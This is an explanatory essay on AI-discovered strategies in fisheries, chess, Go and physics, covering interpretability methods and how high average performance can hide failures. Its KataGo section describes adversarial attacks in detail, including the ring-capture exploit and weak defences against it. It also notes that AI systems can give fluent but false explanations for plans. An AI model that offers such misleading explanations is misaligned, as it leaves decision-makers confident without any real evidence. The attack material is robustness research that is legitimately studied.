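The researchers tried three objectives. The first was the total catch. The second raised each year's catch to the power 0.6 before adding them up, which rewards steady catches. For example, a catch of 1 in each of two years scores 2, while a catch of 2 followed by a catch of 0 scores about 1.5. The third, trophy fishing, counted only fish more than ten years old.

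For each objective, the researchers tuned a constant-rate rule and a precautionary rule by computer search. They also included a default precautionary rule, whose limits come from a standard formula. They trained one neural network that used only biomass and another that used both measurements. Each network trained for six million simulated years, which took less than two hours. They ran every policy 500 times, with each run lasting 1,000 simulated years. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

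| Policy | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 237.3 | 400.6 | 96.4 |
| Default precautionary rule | 228.6 | 364.6 | 91.3 |
| Optimised precautionary rule | 252.8 | 401.7 | 88.5 |
| Network using biomass | 250.3 | 402.4 | 92.7 |
| Network using biomass and mean weight | 249.5 | 391.3 | 126.9 |

The networks did no better than the optimised precautionary rule on total catch, and barely better than a constant rate on steady catches. This surprised the researchers, who had expected mean weight to help with every objective. Very different rules also gave similar catches. The optimised precautionary rule let anglers take up to 63% of the fish in a good year, while the best constant rate was 13%, yet the precautionary rule's long-run catch was only about 7% higher. The researchers conclude that managers have a lot of freedom to pursue other goals without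 losing much yield.

Trophy fishing was different. The network that used both measurements scored 32% more than the best fixed rule.

### Less fishing when there are more fish

The researchers plotted the trophy policy and saw that it allowed more fishing when the mean weight was high, as they might have expected. But once biomass was high, the policy reduced fishing as biomass rose further. A manager who saw only this curve might think the program had made a mistake.

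To understand the policy, the researchers examined its behaviour rather than the inside of the network. They marked the recruitment pulses on a long simulated run to see what the policy did after each one. They also ran 500 simulations, each lasting 30 years and beginning with a pulse, and averaged the results.

After a pulse, the lake fills with small fish and the mean weight drops. The policy stopped fishing for several years while the cohort grew, then allowed a short burst in which anglers took about 75% of the catchable fish. In one burst the researchers examined closely, the cohort was about 10 to 15 years old. The other policies kept fishing at a fairly steady rate, so anglers caught many of these fish before they were old enough to count.

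Biomass alone is a poor guide to this timing because, unlike mean weight, it doesn't distinguish many small fish from fewer large ones. A thousand half-kilogram fish weigh as much as 250 two-kilogram fish, but only the second group may be worth catching for trophies.

The waiting explains why the policy responds to mean weight. It may also explain why the policy fishes less at high biomass, if a very heavy stock usually contains a large cohort that is still growing. The researchers did not test this drop in fishing separately, and it could instead be left over from training. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained a policy for a simpler fishery whose best rule was already known. The policy's total reward was indistinguishable from the best rule's, but it set quotas too low for large stocks, which its simulations rarely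 reached. For walleye, researchers could hold the fishing rate level at high biomass and rerun the simulations. If the score did not change, the drop would probably be an accident of training.

The strategy of waiting dates back to at least 1969, when Carl Walters, who co-wrote the walleye study, showed that fishing in pulses can be best when fishers cannot avoid catching and killing fish of all ages. The program added a way to time the pulses from two noisy measurements, a problem for which fisheries scientists had no standard formula.

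### Were the rival rules good enough?

In the table, the optimised precautionary rule scored 88.5 for trophy fishing, less than the constant-rate rule's 96.4. But a precautionary rule with a lower limit of zero, an upper limit just above zero and a full rate of 8.4% would set the same rate as the best constant-rate rule at all but the very smallest stock sizes. A thorough search should therefore have found a precautionary rule that scored about 96 or better.

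Chance cannot explain the shortfall. Scores varied by 7 or 8 points from run to run, but with 500 runs of each rule, the difference between the averages is uncertain by only about half a point. The search tried 70 combinations of the three numbers that define the rule and evidently missed better ones.

The networks also scored below simpler policies they could have learned. The one that used only biomass could have learned to give a constant rate, but it scored 92.7. For steady catches, the network that used both biomass and mean weight scored lower than the one that used biomass alone, though it could have learned to ignore mean weight. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suggest that a larger network and longer training might have helped in that case.

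A gap of 30 points is much larger than these shortfalls, so the trophy policy's advantage in this simulator is probably real. It is less clear how much of that advantage came from learning. The successful network was the only policy in the comparison that used mean weight, and the network without that input did worse than a constant rate. A fairer comparison would have included a simple rule that also used mean weight, such as closing the lake until the average fish reaches a certain size and then allowing a catch of 75%. If such a rule scored close to 127, managers could use it instead of the network.

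Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in their own work and ran the missing comparison. In *Beyond Expected Value*, they tested a new way to train a program that chooses marine protected areas around New Zealand. In simulations, the new method picked 50 grid cells at a time and left no species endangered, while the older method picked 1,000 at a time and left four. When the older method also picked 50 at a time, it left none endangered either, and it left fewer species in the other threatened categories than the new method did. The new method's main advantage was that it needed only about a third of the training time.

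The other weakness in the walleye evidence is that the researchers trained and tested the policies on the same model. The test runs used new random events, which guards against the lucky scores behind the optimiser's curse, but the simulated fish grew, bred and died by the same equations as in training. If those equations are wrong, the score of 126.9 may be wrong too.

The learned policy could also fail because it relies on survey data, which a constant rate of 8.4% does not use. If the survey nets in a real lake miss more young fish than the simulated nets do, the measured mean weight after a pulse would be too high, and the policy might allow a burst of heavy fishing years too early. To find out how serious this is, researchers could keep the trained policy fixed and run it in many different models, as ICCAT did with its candidate rules. With about 30 lakes, managers could also try the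 policy on a few and learn from the results, which is a form of adaptive management.

Testing on a correct model also puts precautionary rules at a disadvantage, because they are meant to limit the damage when a stock is in worse condition than managers believe. The default precautionary rule scored lowest on both total catch and steadiness, but the test captured little of the protection it is designed to provide.

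### Three species and a hundred retrained policies

An earlier study, *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023), did vary the model. It simulated two competing species of fish and a predator that eats both. In the two hardest versions, people fished for both prey species. In one of these, the growth rate of one prey species also fell by half over 100 years, as a rough stand-in for climate change.

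Each run lasted 200 years unless one of the three species fell about 90% or more below its natural level, which ended the run. The policy then lost all future catches and received a penalty of 100 points divided by the year, so the penalty for a collapse was 10 points in year 10 but only 1 point in year 100.

With a single species, the learned policy was close to a constant escapement rule, which researchers expect to be best or nearly best. With three species but only one fished, all the policies did about equally well. With both prey species fished, the learned policies earned more than either classical rule and had fewer collapses. Constant escapement did worst, although it is the standard solution for one species. The constant-rate rule could avoid most collapses only by fishing less, which reduced its score.

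The learned policy was fairly easy to understand. It resembled constant escapement, but the amount of fish it left in the water depended on the other species. Most runs that ended early did so because the predator nearly died out, and when the predator became scarce, the policy reduced fishing of the predator's prey. Neither classical rule could do this, because neither used the number of predators. As in the walleye study, the learned policy had more information than the rules it was compared with. It also received exact counts of all three species, which no real manager has.

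The researchers then checked whether the result depended on the parameter values they had chosen for the hardest version. They changed each parameter by a random percentage, with a standard deviation between 4% and 20%, and created 100 altered models at each level. For each model, they trained a new learned policy and retuned the constant escapement rule. The learned policies kept their advantage on average.

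This is good evidence that the advantage was not due to a lucky choice of parameters. But it does not show that a policy trained on one model will work in another, because the test used a newly trained policy for each altered model. A real manager has one policy and does not know the true parameters. The test also left out the constant-rate rule, the stronger of the two classical alternatives. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues write that researchers will probably need to train policies on a range of models before using them in real fisheries.

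The single-species policy stopped fishing when the stock fell below the right level, but called for heavy fishing when the fish were almost gone. Early in training, the stock had often collapsed, and a program facing certain collapse scores more by catching the last fish. Collapses then became so rare that the program had little chance to unlearn this behavior. The flaw did almost no harm in tests on the same model because the stock hardly ever fell that low. But if a real fishery declined faster than the model predicted, the policy could wipe out the remaining fish.

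### Where a greedy rule won

In another simulated ecosystem, a learned policy lost to a very simple rule. In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, Yao (2026) trained a program to plan land use in an area of 25 by 25 kilometres on the lake's western shore. At each step, the program converts up to a fifth of one grid cell to a different use, for example from bare ground to crops. The score is the total estimated value of the land, plus bonuses for keeping forests, crops and buildings in connected blocks and for trees beside the water, minus a penalty for crops or buildings beside the water.

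Yao compared the learned policy with a greedy rule, which tries every permitted change in the simulator and makes the one that raises the score most at that step. The greedy rule raised the score by 12.95 points on average and the learned policy by 8.50, while random changes lowered it by 4.82. The greedy rule beat the learned policy on all 24 test grids. The grids came from at most eight patches of land, shifted slightly to make more examples, so the 24 wins are weaker evidence than wins on 24 separate patches would be.

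Yao offers three possible explanations: the learned policy had no information about where the water was, it had not finished training, or it had not explored enough of the 2,500 possible actions. The detailed scores fit the first explanation best. The two methods scored almost the same on land types alone, but the learned policy left some crops or buildings beside the water and the greedy rule left none. The greedy rule used the full score, which includes the position of the water, so this time the learned policy had less information than the greedy rule.

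The scoring gives built-up land a higher value than forest, which also raises the question of who decides what a model contains. When Yao removed the bonuses and penalties for location, the learned policy spread buildings aggressively across the map.

Greedy choices work well in the land-planning simulation because the land stays as the planner leaves it and most changes bring their benefits immediately. By contrast, the walleye trophy policy's advantage came from closing the lake for years at a time. A greedy rule for total catch would take every fish it could in the first year.

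## Can people come to understand what a machine has discovered?

The researchers who explained the walleye policy watched its behaviour without looking inside its neural network. That was enough to understand what the strategy does, when it does it and why it works. A neural network turns its input into an output through a very long series of simple calculations. To understand the network itself, people have to find out what the numbers produced along the way represent and how they affect the output.

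People can understand a strategy without understanding the network that produced it, and vice versa. A club player can follow a chess plan with no idea how a computer found it. An engineer might find the numbers in a chess network that track the safety of the king and still be unable to tell whether the network's next move is good. Someone deciding whether to use a strategy mainly needs to understand the strategy, but if nobody can make sense of how it behaves, they can also look for the reason in the network.

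### Human ideas in a self-taught network

AlphaZero learned chess without being given any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched its network for ideas that chess players would recognise (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). The network processes each position in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*.

The researchers used *linear probes* to test what information a layer of the network contained. For example, for any position, an ordinary program can compute whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. The researchers ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network, recorded the activations at one layer, and looked for a weighted sum of them that predicted the program's answer. They then tested this sum on other positions. If it still predicted well, that layer contained the information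 in a form that was easy to extract.

They repeated this for more than a hundred ideas, at every layer and at many stages of training. For many ideas, the probes did badly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. The researchers also tried to use the number of pieces each side had to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning. The weight for each piece settled close to the value that chess books give it, so the program had learned on its own roughly how many pawns a rook is worth.

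A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, calculates a score called "imbalance". The researchers could use probes to read this score from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last of its main layers, and the score barely helped them predict AlphaZero's evaluations. Most probes also stopped improving about halfway through the network, so the later layers were doing something that was not on the researchers' list of human ideas.

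A network's preferences can also be accidents of training. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many players today consider two of Black's replies equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the second reply a probability nearly as high. Someone who studied only one of these networks might have explained in detail why its preferred reply is better, when it probably isn't.

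### Looking for ideas that people lack

Probes can find only ideas that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find new ones and teach them to people.

They represented each concept as a *vector*, a list of weights, one for every activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position.

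To find such vectors, they began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, so its expected score against the weaker one was about 61%. A disagreement between them suggests the position involves something AlphaZero learned late in training.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a best line of play and many worse ones. The researchers looked for a vector whose score was higher at each step of the best line than at the same step of the worse lines. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the comparison. Suppose a layer had only three activations, which were 2, 5 and 1 on the best line and 2, 3 and 4 on a worse one. A weight of 1 on the second activation and 0 on the others would separate the two lines, with scores of 5 and 3. A weight of −1 on the third and 0 on the others would also separate them, with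 scores of −1 and −4. Because some vectors separate a pair of lines only by accident, the researchers compared the best line with several worse ones that branched off at different points, which rules out many of these vectors. Among the vectors that passed every comparison, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, ignoring signs. This tends to set most weights to zero and leave a simpler concept.

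Many of these vectors were useless or described something chess players already knew, so the researchers applied two filters.

The first was *teachability*. For each vector, they found other positions where AlphaZero's best line fitted the same concept. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained this "student" on some of them, and tested it on the rest. A student trained on examples of a real concept should do better on new examples than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

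The second filter was *novelty*. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns of activation from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed its vector more accurately than the human patterns did, no matter how many patterns the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 2% of the original ones.

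The novelty filter measures what grandmasters play rather than what they know. A grandmaster might know an idea but rarely get a chance to use it, or might have considered it and decided it was bad.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's best lines, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers didn't name or describe the concepts, so the grandmasters had to learn them from examples alone. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

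| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth grandmaster's change as 6%, which does not match its own counts.)

All four grandmasters improved, but the study is very small. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too low. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains, three ties and two losses totalling 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, compared with about seven using the reported figure, so there is still some evidence of improvement,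 but it is much weaker than the paper suggests.

There was also no control group. The grandmasters might have improved because the new puzzles were easier. They might also have just learned to look for stranger moves, which would help with any puzzle taken from AlphaZero's play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. They had dealt with the same problem in their experiments on student networks by training some of the networks on random positions. Similarly, a control group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles and then taken the same final test.

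Even a large improvement would show only that the grandmasters had come to agree with AlphaZero more often. The researchers did not test whether the grandmasters won more games, and they could not say exactly what the concepts were. They describe one as roughly moving pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label is an oversimplification.

### What Go professionals learned

Go offers much more evidence about how people learn from machines, because professionals have studied with superhuman programs for years and their games are recorded.

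*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and measured how far each lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the move chosen by Leela Zero, a free Go program. The average loss was 3.5 percentage points. It hardly changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, when players could study only the moves AlphaGo had made. It fell clearly after the release of Leela Zero in October 2017, which also showed players the other moves it had considered, its estimate of the chance of winning after each, and how it predicted the game would continue. The fall occurred only in each player's first 50 moves.

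Players doing South Korea's compulsory military service had little access to these programs, and they didn't show the same improvement. But they also had less time to study Go and could play in at most about one tournament a month, so the programs may not account for the whole difference.

Shin and colleagues conclude that people learned from the program's "reasoning processes". This overstates what they learned, because an expected continuation shows what the program would do next, but not why its network rates the resulting position highly. The professionals seem to have learned a good deal about strategy with little insight into the network. They could also have Leela Zero analyze any position immediately, and this practice may have mattered as much as the extra information.

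A larger study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), tested whether players had just memorised the programs' moves. It used KataGo to judge 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo's victory, the move that left them was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was only 0.09 points worse.

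Memorisation can't explain all of this improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these moves improved too. Some of them could still have come from memory, since players also studied with other programs. The improvement between moves 21 and 50 is better evidence, because by move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that appeared in no earlier game. The players had probably learned something they could apply to positions they had never seen.

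Other changes look more like copying. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight moves played in a corner of the board. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of the total before players had access to strong programs, and as much as 37% afterwards. One pattern rose from almost zero to 18.7%. The change was greatest among the best players. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 67% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think the best players were better able to understand moves that came without an explanation. But the figures would look the same if the best players had simply copied the programs more thoroughly.

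These findings are consistent with the increase in novelty, because players can combine a few standard corner patterns into whole-board positions that nobody has seen. The size of the change depends on what researchers count. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) looked at the very first moves in more than 118,000 games since 1600 and found that AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption.

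### Copying a policy into a form people can read

Professional Go players have years to absorb a new style, but a hospital or a fisheries agency may want something its staff can read in an afternoon. One approach is *distillation*, training a simpler policy to imitate a complicated one. The simpler policy is often a short program or a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In a tree for the walleye lake, one question might be whether the average fish weighs more than a certain amount. If the answer is no, the agency closes the lake.

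The standard method is VIPER, which Osbert Bastani and colleagues introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It works as follows:

1. Run the network and record the states it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Train a decision tree to predict those actions.
3. Run the tree, record the states it reaches, and look up what the network would have done in each.
4. Add these examples to the records and train a new tree.
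5. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the tree that performs best.

Running the tree matters because its small mistakes can lead to states the network never reaches. A tree trained only on the network's own runs would have no examples of how to recover.

People usually measure the *fidelity* of a copy as the share of states in which it takes the same action as the original. This can be very misleading. Suppose a fishing policy meets 990 ordinary states and 10 in which the stock is close to collapse. The worst possible action loses 1 point in an ordinary state and 200 near collapse. A copy that gets every ordinary state right and every dangerous one wrong has a fidelity of 99%, but it would destroy the fishery.

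VIPER reduces this problem by giving more weight to states where a mistake could do more harm. *MAVIPER* (2022) explains that a state's weight is the difference between the network's estimate of the state's value and its estimate of the value after the worst available action. In the example, the ordinary states have a total weight of 990 and the dangerous ones a total of 2,000, so the copy that seemed 99% right is wrong on 67% of the total weight.

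The weights can't help with a danger that never appears in the records. If a stock comes close to collapse in one run in 1,000, and the training uses 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains an example. The tree's advice for that situation then depends on how its questions happened to divide the other states. The weights also come from the network's own estimates, so if those estimates don't show that a state is dangerous, VIPER will not emphasise it.

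The number of points the tree loses by departing from the network is a better measure of the copy than fidelity. At each step, people can compare the network's estimate of the points that will follow its own action with its estimate for the tree's action. If these estimates are accurate and the tree loses an average of 0.02 points a step over 100 steps, it will score 2 points less in total. The average must be taken over the states that the tree itself reaches, and even a low average can include a rare disaster.

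The copy also has to be small enough to read. A tree with four yes-or-no questions in a row has at most 16 endings, but one with 20 can have more than a million. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can trace the rules behind any single decision by a VIPER tree, but cannot work through the calculations themselves when the tree is deep. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than those from an earlier method, but still do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

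The tree's fidelity to the network matters only if people keep using the network and treat the tree as an explanation of it. They can also discard the network and use the tree instead. Bastani and colleagues did this with a simplified version of the video game Pong, and proved that their tree would never lose. The proof is about the tree itself, so it holds whether or not the tree closely matches the network.

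Something similar can happen in science. In January 2026, the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente described a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. They found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which researchers can measure and test without the network.

### Why highlighted pictures mislead

When a program plays a video game from the images on the screen, researchers often try to explain its choices with a *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the parts of the screen that most influence the program's output. One way to make a map is to blur a small patch of the screen, record how much the output changes, and repeat this for every patch.

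The map shows only which parts of the input the program's output is sensitive to. A person has to interpret why they matter. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and strong players open a tunnel so that the ball can get behind the wall. A map that highlights the area around a tunnel does not by itself show that the program has learned to aim for tunnels, although a viewer could easily conclude that it has.

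Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used such maps and found that the researchers' explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They proposed turning each explanation into a prediction and changing the game to test it. For example, if a program playing Breakout has learned what a tunnel is, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when it is moved to another part of the wall. When they rearranged the bricks, the highlighting did not reliably follow the tunnel. The tunnel explanation had seemed convincing because people had seen only the arrangements that came up in normal play.

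Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned numbers in image-recognition networks with random ones. The networks could no longer recognise anything, but several kinds of saliency map looked much the same as before. These maps mostly traced edges in the picture, which a person would also expect a working network to use.

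Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps for exploration rather than explanation. Researchers can use a map to choose what to test next, but they need the test results as evidence for any explanation.

### Gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists have had mixed success understanding a set of machine-made designs for gravitational-wave detectors. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space that come from events such as collisions between black holes. Detectors like LIGO in the United States split a laser beam, send the two halves along arms several kilometres long, and recombine them. A passing wave changes the lengths of the arms by slightly different amounts, which alters the combined light.

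In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), published in *Physical Review X* in 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used a computer to search for better detector designs. They described a large grid that could hold lasers, mirrors and other parts, each with adjustable settings. A program then changed the settings to make the simulated detector as sensitive as possible. The researchers published more than 50 designs that, in simulation, outperformed plans for the next generation of detectors.

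Adhikari told Quanta Magazine in 2025 that the early designs were an incomprehensible mess, with none of the symmetry a person would have given them. The researchers had to simplify the program's designs before they could study the ideas behind them. One design had an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the sensor. After months of work, they concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice. They have not yet explained many of the other designs.

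The simulator can score a design whether or not anyone can explain it, but a high score may come from an error in the simulator that the search exploited. The ring is also supported by a theory that physicists developed without this simulator, which an unexplained design is not. Physicists should therefore want more evidence for an unexplained design, such as results from a second simulator or a small prototype, before they pay for a full-size version.

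### What an explanation adds

A good explanation lets people predict where a strategy will stop working. In one of the puzzles that Schut and colleagues used, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn one square. It then moves the bishop back to the square that the grandmaster studying the puzzle had wanted to play it to immediately, so the first move looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a bishop and a knight, worth six together. White comes out ahead because the pawn's advance has left Black's king exposed. Someone who understands this can predict that the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

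A player who knows this can tell when to copy the sacrifice, while one who knows only that AlphaZero won with it might try it in a position that looks almost the same and lose. Similarly, people can use an explanation of a fishing policy to identify conditions in which the policy should fail, then simulate them before putting real fish at risk. If the policy succeeds where the explanation predicts failure, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

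An explanation that makes no such prediction may do harm, because a plausible but false account makes people more confident without giving them any evidence. Suppose a manager thinks a new strategy has a 50% chance of working. If experts can find a convincing story for 90% of good strategies and also for 90% of bad ones, hearing such a story should leave the manager at 50%, but in practice it would probably make the manager much more confident. The problem grows when an AI system writes the explanation, since it can produce a fluent reason for almost any plan. Some researchers therefore want to train systems to give arguments that people can check.

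Suppose the experts use their explanation to predict a condition under which the strategy will fail, and a test shows that it fails there. If a true explanation passes this kind of test 80% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, an explanation that started with a 50% chance of being true now has an 89% chance. The manager has also learned one situation in which not to use the strategy.

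## How can a strategy that wins on average still fail?

A win rate or a mean catch is an average over the situations that came up in testing, so a strategy can have an excellent average and still fail every time in a situation the tests rarely included. The clearest evidence comes from Go, where programs far stronger than any professional lost to an opponent that amateurs can beat. People therefore need to search for such failures. A good explanation of the strategy suggests where to look, but they can also search without one.

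### An attack on KataGo

KataGo learned Go mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained to make a particular opponent play badly.

The attacking program began with random play and trained against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because imitating KataGo's moves would have produced another ordinary Go player. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, then ones that searched more before each move.

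A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers barred KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, so they trained another attacker against the repaired program.

The new attacker found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but does not take them. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

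Training this attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo's search made 4,096 *visits* (roughly, positions examined) before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at this setting. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

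A person can use the same method. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* reports that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, was one level below the top amateur rank. After studying the attacker's games, he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help, according to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*. He also won after giving a KataGo program a nine-stone head start. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. People had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses.

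### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a *transformer*, a network that can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that its *convolutional* network, which combines information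 from small neighbourhoods of the board, might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings.

They then trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defender | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
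| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the defender had 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* reports that the attacker in the first row won 27% at 65,536 visits. But none of the defences removed the weakness, and nearly all the reliable attacks were versions of the same ring, which a novice who has been told about it can easily defend against. The programs had trained on a great many examples and learned to handle those particular rings without learning how to handle rings in general.

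The transformer's losses make the convolutional network an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of such methods in a fighting game. The methods generally produced policies that were harder to exploit, but a program trained to exploit these policies still learned to beat every one more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and kicking low at the right moment.

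It is less clear how well the Go programs of 2026 would hold up, because the newest KataGo network in a published attack test appears to be from May 2024. 网易's *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！* (2026) quotes Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo, as saying in August 2026 that people can now beat the strongest programs by pretending to play terribly, and that another professional, Jiang Weijie, had shown him how. This is weak evidence about current programs, because the report is a user's post with no game records, and the wins it credits to the Japanese professional Shibano Ryunosuke were against older versions.

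Ke also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the weakness, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He may be right that AlphaGo could be exploited. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 65% of games against a replica of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, at 800 visits.

Shin Jinseo won a handicap match against KataGo in July 2026. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026). His win is some evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength, but little evidence about how it handles rings.

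### What a high win rate is evidence for

Suppose dangerous rings come up in one of every 10,000 ordinary games, and a program loses all of them. This lowers its win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. An opponent who can create a ring in every game will still beat the program almost every time. Both win rates are accurate, but they are averages over different sets of games.

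A program's strength against ordinary opponents is good evidence that it plays ordinary positions well. The attacks give professionals little reason to stop using KataGo to study their games, because its record in such games is extensive and rings of stones are rare in them. But the attacks show that this record is not reliable evidence of how well KataGo plays positions that neither it nor its usual opponents produce.

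A new strategy can run into this problem without any attacker, because it may itself lead to situations that nobody has sampled. The learned walleye policy closes a lake for years while a large group of young fish grows up. If anglers on a real lake have always fished at a steady rate, a manager could have decades of good data about the lake but few records of what happens when it fills with older fish. Those fish might grow more slowly or catch more diseases than they do in the simulator.

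Human experts have the same difficulty. In the first game of the 2026 match, KataGo's second move was an approach from an unusual distance. Shin thought the move might have been a one-point mistake, but told reporters it had made a month of preparation useless (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

Some strong programs may have no weakness as bad as the ring. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit, but they accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

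### Testing without the right answer

People can find some errors without knowing the correct answer. Suppose a program estimates that a fish stock has a 30% chance of collapsing within five years and a 20% chance of collapsing within ten. Nobody knows the true chances, but the ten-year chance cannot be smaller than the five-year chance, so at least one estimate is wrong. In a *consistency check* like this one, the tester finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, then looks for cases where the program's answers are not.

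Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers used four checks and counted how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than 0.25:

- Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling should not change its rating. It did in 0.6% of 200,000 positions.
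- Playing the program's own recommended move should not change the rating much. It did in 0.2% of 400,000 positions.
- Playing the only legal move should not change the rating. It did in 0.05% of 400,000.
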